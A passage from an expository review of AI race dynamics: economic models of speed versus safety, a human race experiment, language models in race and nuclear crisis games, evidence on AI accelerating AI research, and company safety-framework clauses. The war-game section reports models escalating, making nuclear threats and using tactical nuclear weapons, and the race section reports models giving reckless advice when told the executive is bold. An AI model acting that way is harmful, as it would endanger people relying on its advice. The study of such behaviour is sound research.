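Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain firms only within this range, and that restraining them below it would hold back useful innovation. This advice depends on counting only what firms earn. A 30 per cent chance of disaster looks acceptable because a firm loses only its earnings in a disaster. The thresholds for short races stay the same if a disaster also ruins the rival, but the model leaves out harm to the public.

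In a long race, the prize is so distant that firms care mainly about market income. With the paper's example numbers and no monitoring, two safe firms earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe firms earn 2 each if they avoid disaster, because they save the cost of precautions. Their speed gives them no advantage, since two fast firms split the market just as two slow ones do. Both would earn more on average by cutting corners if the chance of disaster were below 50 per cent. Yet firms often remain careful at lower risks than that. The dilemma therefore reverses, with firms taking too few risks, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage them to take more.

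Firms remain careful partly because a long race leaves time for retaliation. Some firms in the simulation start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. But in the model, these firms can copy an unsafe rival round after round without risking disaster themselves. If they ran the same risk, they would lose out to unsafe firms whenever *p* was below 50 per cent, and the reversed dilemma would disappear when there was no monitoring. The advice to encourage risk-taking is therefore less well supported than the thresholds for short races.

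The length of the race can determine how firms behave even if the danger stays the same. With a 60 per cent chance of disaster, unsafe firms dominate when the prize is 100 steps away, but careful firms dominate when it is a million steps away. But halving the time each step takes would not change the number of steps. It would make firms less careful only if they earned their market income by the year, because each step would then bring in half as much and the prize would matter more by comparison.

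### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a model in which the severity of a possible disaster has no effect on whether rivals race. This contradicts the common assumption that they would stop if the disaster were bad enough.

Suppose two countries are close to being able to deploy AGI. It is worth 20 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs 8. It has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is not safe, each country loses 100.

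- The country that goes first gets 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12.
- The country that lets its rival go first gets −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Both results are bad, but going first is better by 8. If each country lost 1,000 in the disaster instead, the results would be −192 and −200, and going first would still be better by 8. The loss cancels out because both countries suffer it, whichever one caused the disaster.

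With these numbers, a country prefers going first if AGI is worth more than 10, but expects to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because both countries rush to deploy AGI even though they expect this to leave them worse off. If the loss from the disaster doubles to 200, the region extends from 10 to 60.

A country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an additional reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Going first then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy AGI even if the technology itself were worth nothing. This motive grows stronger the more the country fears a disaster.

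This argument compares going first with letting the rival go first. It leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, which would give both of them 0, a better result than either of those above. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Countries in that model choose before a race has started, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if you don't. If a country's restraint might persuade its rival to hold back too, the cost of disaster no longer cancels out, and a greater danger gives the country more reason to stop.

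Tan's formulas for when a country deploys AGI do not include how quickly AGI's value grows. The pace of progress still affects the outcome, because AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on its safety, and faster progress leaves them less time. If ten years of research give an 80 per cent chance of safe AGI, five years give about 55 per cent in the model. AGI then has to be worth 14.5 instead of 10 before a country prefers to go first, because it is less likely to work, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 45 per cent. Faster progress therefore hardly weakens the motive to race and makes disaster much more likely.

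Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A government could make whoever deploys uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit, or the rivals could agree in advance to share the winnings. In Tan's example, promising the loser about 42 per cent would be enough to stop both countries from deploying too early. The deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could afford if the disaster were the end of civilisation.

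### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies makes each of them devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

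Wioletta Dziuda, of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, told the school (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Tan reasons the same way. This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask governments to regulate it, yet continue to invest billions of dollars in it. A rule that binds everyone would let each company be more careful without falling behind. This behaviour would also make sense if the companies wanted rules that kept out new competitors, so it does not show that the model is right.

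This model is unusual because faster progress can go together with greater safety. Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes disaster less likely if there are few companies, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more likely if there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore doubt that restricting computing power would always help. Governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

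### Why three companies would race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes to a race. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI development and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all three.

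If each company spends half of its computing power on this research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximised the companies' combined gains would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers understand more when they reach each new level of capability.

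In Gan's model, a racing company would accept a month of delay only if the delay reduced the danger by at least about 8.3 per cent. This threshold has three parts.

| Reason for refusing to wait | Reduction in danger needed per month |
|---|---|
| Money now is worth more than money later | 0.25% |
| The company ignores the danger it spares its rivals | 0.50% |
| Waiting makes the company less likely to win the prize | 7.5% |

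If all three companies decided together, only the reason in the top row would apply, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent. Slowing down protects all three, but a company deciding alone counts only a third of the benefit, so it would require three times the reduction, or 0.75 per cent. The contest accounts for the rest of the reduction it requires, because each month of delay lowers its odds of beating a given rival by about 7 per cent and the prize makes up half of what is at stake.

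The 7.5 per cent is a calculated figure, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much the contest had to reward speed to make them do so. This method attributes to the contest everything the other two reasons could not explain.

The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on which motive is removed first, because the motives reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will also take bigger risks to win. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 91 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes the companies count all the danger they cause, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of it. The average of the two is 65 per cent.

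These shares are smaller if AI is less dangerous. When a full-speed takeoff has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the shares are 69, 20 and 44 per cent, so on average companies' disregard for each other matters more than the contest. When the chance is below about 12 per cent, the companies would use more than half of their computing power for capability research even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys did not ask them to assume a full-speed takeoff. The conclusion that companies race mainly for the prize therefore depends on AI being much more dangerous than most researchers think.

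With two companies instead of three, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months and has a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With four, it lasts less than 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but in this model an additional company changes the total danger only if the companies change their pace. If each new company instead adds its own danger, each may race less hard, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

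A company can achieve little by slowing down alone. If one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all choose the slow pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead. Gan accepts that this is an ideal. Real companies publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

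Gan also varied the length of the takeoff while keeping the reward for speed the same.

| Takeoff if companies spend half of their computing power on capability research | Share they choose to spend | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% |

Companies race harder when the technology is advancing faster. A month of delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also adds a month of exposure to AI that nobody fully understands. A short takeoff has the same total danger spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous. At the 50 per cent share, the benefit of extra knowledge is about 11 per cent a month for both the 9-month and the 18-month takeoff. The harm from extra exposure is 6.4 per cent a month in the 9-month takeoff and 2.6 per cent in the 18-month one, so companies gain less by waiting when progress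 is fast.

The chance of catastrophe changes much less than the companies' behaviour because Gan's comparison gives every takeoff, whatever its length, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at the 50 per cent share. If a shorter takeoff were more dangerous in itself, because it left less time for safety research, faster progress would have a much bigger effect.

### What faster progress does in each model

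The models above mostly treat progress as having one speed. Fudenberg and Koh give capability and safety separate speeds. In their model, safety research steadily raises the level of AI that people can handle, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company goes beyond that level. Two companies can either race or slow down to stay within it.

Suppose that each unit of progress raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Companies can advance by up to 1 unit a year, but safety research keeps up with only 0.5. When both race, they move 0.5 units a year beyond the safe level, and each one's profits grow by an extra 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster beyond the safe level is a constant annual rate. If it is below 5 per cent, the companies cannot sustain restraint. If it is above 10 per cent, constant racing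 is no longer stable, because a company that holds back while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 20 = 10 per cent a year. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt.

Suppose that capability can advance by 2 units a year while safety research still advances by 0.5. This triples the gap between them, so the two thresholds rise to 15 and 30 per cent. A risk of 12 per cent a year, which used to be high enough to rule out constant racing, is now too low to sustain restraint. If safety research had also sped up, to 1.5 units a year, the gap and the thresholds would have stayed the same. In this model, faster progress is a problem only when it widens the gap between what companies can build and what they can build safely.

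| Model | What faster progress means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, because the model has no dates | None |
| Han and colleagues | Fewer steps before the prize | Firms take fewer precautions when the chance of disaster is moderate |
| Tan | Less time for safety research | Almost the same motive to race, but more danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More resources for each company | Less danger with few companies, more with many |
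| Gan | A shorter takeoff | Companies race harder |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Capability pulling further ahead of safety | Restraint is harder to sustain |

The models differ partly on whether safety takes time or money. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, so anything that brings deployment forward makes it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that companies can buy safety, so the resources that speed up AI can also make it safer. Each assumption is probably true of some precautions. A company can run more automated tests by using more computers, but it needs a full year to observe how a system behaves over a year of use. If AI begins to do much of the safety research, more of the work will depend on computing power rather than elapsed time.

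The models also differ on what happens when one competitor holds back. In Tan's model, its rival deploys anyway, so fear of disaster restrains nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can see its competitor's actions and respond, and a large enough danger makes both careful. Secrecy weakens this restraint because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Monitoring can therefore make a race safer, even though the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* were safest when they had no information. Those teams chose only once, so they could use information about their rivals to cut their safety margins but not to reward restraint.

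All six models concern rivalry and the accidents it might cause, so they support the claim that faster technological progress intensifies social conflict only if the rivalry or the accidents lead to open conflict. They also assume that companies and states calculate their interests correctly, which people may not do when they are afraid of losing.

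## How people and language models play race games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people choose between speed and safety when a little money is at stake. Han had earlier co-written the theoretical model behind the experiment.

Economists had run related experiments before, including a repeated patent race that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002. Fernández Domingos and Han write that people in contest experiments often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes most of the prize. But few of these experiments let players advance faster by taking risks whose danger accumulated over time.

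### A race for two pounds

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played as a company racing an anonymous stranger for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. They also earned a few units of play money each round.

| Your earnings in the round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
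|---|---|---|
| **You play safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got half each.

A race winner who had played unsafe could lose all their earnings in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

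A short game shows why a player who is behind is tempted to play unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent. In round one, A plays safe and B plays unsafe, and then both play safe through round four. A now has 4 steps and 3.6 units, and B has 4.5 steps and 5.4 units. If the race ends after round five, their average earnings are as follows, with A's first.

| Round five | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
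|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 4.6, 93.6 | 4.2, 81.9 |
| **A plays unsafe** | 49.3, 49.3 | 5.6, 81.6 |

If both play safe, B wins by half a step and A leaves with 4.6 units. If only A plays unsafe, they tie. A then has 6 units from the rounds and 50 from the prize, but a 12 per cent chance of losing it all because one of A's five moves was unsafe. A's average payoff is therefore 49.3 units, more than ten times what A gets if both play safe.

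A does better by playing unsafe whatever B does. B has a prize to protect and does best by copying A, so if B expects A to play unsafe, B should too. The race then becomes more dangerous, although B would have been happy to play safe. Raising the maximum risk to 90 per cent barely helps, because A's 49.3 only falls to 45.9. In the real game, A would not know that round five was the last and might still have time to catch up later, so the temptation to play unsafe would be weaker.

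### Copying the rival

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a winner who played unsafe 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

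The gap between the 10 per cent group and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. It may not be due to risk. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The differences were not significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

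Players' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles did not play unsafe significantly more or less often than the others.

The best predictor of whether a player would play unsafe was the rival's last move. Seeing a rival play unsafe multiplied the odds of doing the same by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was smaller in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, and it fell just short of statistical significance for players who had just played safe themselves. But the researchers had paired strangers at random, so if both players in a pair were unusually reckless, they had probably influenced each other.

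The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put people in front, so the leaders included many who habitually played unsafe. The researchers looked for these effects only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

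People responded to danger much less sharply than the theory predicts. At standard settings, the researchers' model of how strategies spread predicts unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. The model fitted people's behaviour best when the researchers assumed that players learned very little from their earnings and often acted at random. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact thresholds in models of this kind, such as the 33 and 78 per cent given earlier for short races.

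### Language models in the same race

A company or an army might ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for advice on how to compete. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven such models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows the share of unsafe moves for people and for the five models with published figures at each risk level.

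| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played unsafe in 33 and 22 per cent of the first five rounds. Opus 5 responded to risk more sharply than any human group, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move.

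Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in how players acted over the first five rounds, though 13 per cent of the players' records fitted none of them. People used all eleven, while Sonnet 5 used two of them in 93 per cent of its games and Opus 5 used the same two in all of its games. This difference may partly reflect the comparison, which sets 340 different people against one model playing 60 times. A single person who played 60 times might be just as repetitive. The result still matters if many companies take advice from the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

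Instructions also strongly affected how the models played. When the researchers described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that wanted reckless advice could therefore get it by instructing the model this way.

It is unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected earnings only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

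An extension of the game to three, four and five companies used only the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate of unsafe play rose steadily, although theoretical models of crowded races suggest it would. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe far more often with three companies than with two, but the earnings per round had also changed. The companies now shared the same small market, so five companies that all played safe would each lose 0.2 units a round.

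In races with several companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the researchers told it to be bold, the leaders became the more reckless players. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who had already taken many risks had moved into the lead, not because being ahead made them reckless.

### Language models in war games

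War games come closer to open conflict than the race game, in which unsafe moves endanger only the player who makes them. In an early example, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). The models could negotiate, disarm, build up their forces or attack. All five models tended to escalate, and all built up their armed forces even when no country had been attacked. Three, including one without safety training, occasionally used nuclear weapons.

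Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are not reliably peaceful either. A 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. The models could choose among eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never chose any of them in 329 turns.

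Some of these crises had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A side that is losing as the deadline approaches has little to lose by taking a risk, like A in the race game. But Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one. Each deadline was also part of a particular story, so the games cannot separate the effects of time pressure and plot.

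For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on questions of nuclear policy. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatening to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Because the answers are so unstable, they are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis.

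Language models are a poor guide to how people would behave. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of students. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second, which is about what random picks from the three to six options would produce. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, so escalation in such games may come partly from how the scenarios are written.

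*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game and changed one feature at a time. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack, and the game ended at the first attack. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the models did not know how long the game would last.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
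| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Part of the rise with three players would occur even if players behaved the same way, because one more player can start a war. The result for a known ending is more relevant to the pace of progress. Manheim argued that cooperation becomes harder when people expect the rules to change before they can punish a cheat, and here restraint collapsed when the players knew that the game would end. But people rarely know which round will be the last when technology advances quickly. The models may also have been repeating the textbook argument for attacking in the final round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

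### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varied the pace of technological progress, and in the race game pace could not have made any difference. If a safe move advanced a player by 2 steps and an unsafe one by 3, the same choices would still produce the same winner and earnings. Pace can matter only if something else in the game fails to keep up, such as safety research or the players' knowledge of each other.

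The human experiment also leaves out much of what might restrain or provoke real rivals. The players could not talk, would never knowingly meet again and had no regulator or public to answer to. A company that faces the same rivals for years has more reason to build trust, but it also has far more to win than the £2 in the experiment. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one.

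A better test would randomly assign pairs to a slow or a fast version of the game. The technology might improve by 1 level a round in the slow version and by 4 in the fast one. Safety research would advance by 1 level a round in both, and the danger would depend on the gap between technology and safety. A third version, in which each improvement was larger than the last, would separate the effect of acceleration from that of pace. Players would also need a way to fight, such as paying to destroy some of their rival's progress, because taking a risk is not the same as attacking someone. Researchers could count the attacks per round among pairs that had reached the same level of technology. More frequent attacks by the fast pairs would be direct evidence that faster progress intensifies conflict, at least among strangers playing for small sums.

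## What AI companies did as progress quickened

Since 2023, competition in the AI industry has resembled this experiment. The stakes are far higher than £2, and the technology began to improve faster while the companies were competing. But the companies were not randomly assigned to faster or slower progress, and they keep much of the relevant information secret.

### How much faster AI improved

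Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. The best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

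The rise since 2024 follows a straight line, so by this measure the pace of progress jumped once and then stayed high. Rivalry should have stayed intense if it depends on how fast progress is, and eased if it depends on whether progress is speeding up.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. In its original data, this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. To look for acceleration, Epoch AI put these lengths on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. It found that the doubling sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

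Measured task lengths depend on the choice of tasks, however. A revision in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year for the same models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

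### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most of the disagreement is about a possible second speed-up at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, starting in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

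*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. Readers cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so rivalry makes the pace of progress harder for outsiders to measure.

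Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI progress has doubled in speed, as estimated, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the speed through labour alone requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is roughly ten times, allowing for a range of assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, methods would need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which requires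 about three times as much labour.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. The best scores jumped in 2024 because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's scores did not jump until late 2025, by about the same amount. If AI's help with research had caused the second jump, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up again too, to about four times its original pace. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, which would make sense if Anthropic was late to adopt the training methods behind reasoning models.

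Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. The chart has too few points to settle which account is right.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, and that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. But they failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

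OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these figures. If a researcher spends half the day coding and an agent makes that part ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55 per cent as long, so the researcher gets only 1.8 times as much done. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI in November than in July but running hardly any more experiments each, and cites this as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic.

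Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal records with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts implied that AI could do tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents did. These gaps mainly concern how capable the agents were, since agents that can only do short tasks may still be improving quickly. But Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

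Google's evidence is harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Less than seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI did a large share of the work but only replaced other sources of progress that were running out. But Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a product, while the October report backed its finding with measurements.

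The speed-up in 2024 is well established. Anthropic probably sped up again in late 2025, but the amount is uncertain and the reasons are disputed. There is little sign yet that the whole industry sped up again.

### Release dates and testing times

Whether companies are releasing models more often depends on what counts as a new model. Google still releases a new generation of Gemini about once a year (Gemini 1 in December 2023, Gemini 2 in December 2024, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 in October 2026). But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, or one every 12 days. Anthropic's main releases came about four months apart until October 2024 and less than three months apart over the following year, but several of the later ones were modest upgrades.

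How long a model stays the best is a measure that depends less on how companies name their models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, holds the record for time at the top of the capabilities index. By the index's dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. The margin between them was within the measurement error, so the lead may not have changed hands. But the contest was close, and the patent-race models predict the most effort in close contests.

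Companies publish little about how long they test models before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, but that some testers had only days with newer models. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. A company could release a model every 80 days and still test each one for six months by testing two or three at once. However, frequent releases make long tests more expensive, because a finished model earns nothing during testing and may soon be out of date.

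The time between training and release can also understate how much testing a company does. After security failures in July 2026, OpenAI began to require evidence of safe behaviour throughout training. Tests done during training would not lengthen the wait before release. A fair comparison would need to count the hours of testing, the serious problems testers found, and how often a problem delayed a launch.

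### What the companies reserve the right to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. All three frameworks eventually made some of these precautions depend on what competitors did.

| Framework | What it allowed | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosening restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe is near | Consult governments and make the case public where possible |
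| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google, February 2025 | Making its adoption of the framework depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures | None comparable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, say so publicly, avoid adding meaningfully to the risk and stay more protective than that developer |

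The reasoning behind these clauses is that precautions achieve less when other companies do not take them. Google's framework gives this reason for treating some measures as recommendations for the whole industry. If criminals can steal one company's model, a second company does little to protect the public by guarding an equally capable one. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a second careless company increases the chance of disaster.

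OpenAI wrote its last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. Suppose protection runs from 0 to 100, and two careful companies are at 80 when a third releases a dangerous model at 20. Both careful companies could drop to 21 and still meet the condition. They couldn't undercut the third company, but their users could lose most of their protection. The ban on adding meaningfully to the risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful.

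In the same revision, OpenAI said that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up with the faster pace. It also removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks and left it to other policies.

Anthropic made the biggest change to its safety policy in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of the policy dropped the promise to pause alone, and separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense when AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were "blazing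 ahead". In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for making them safer.

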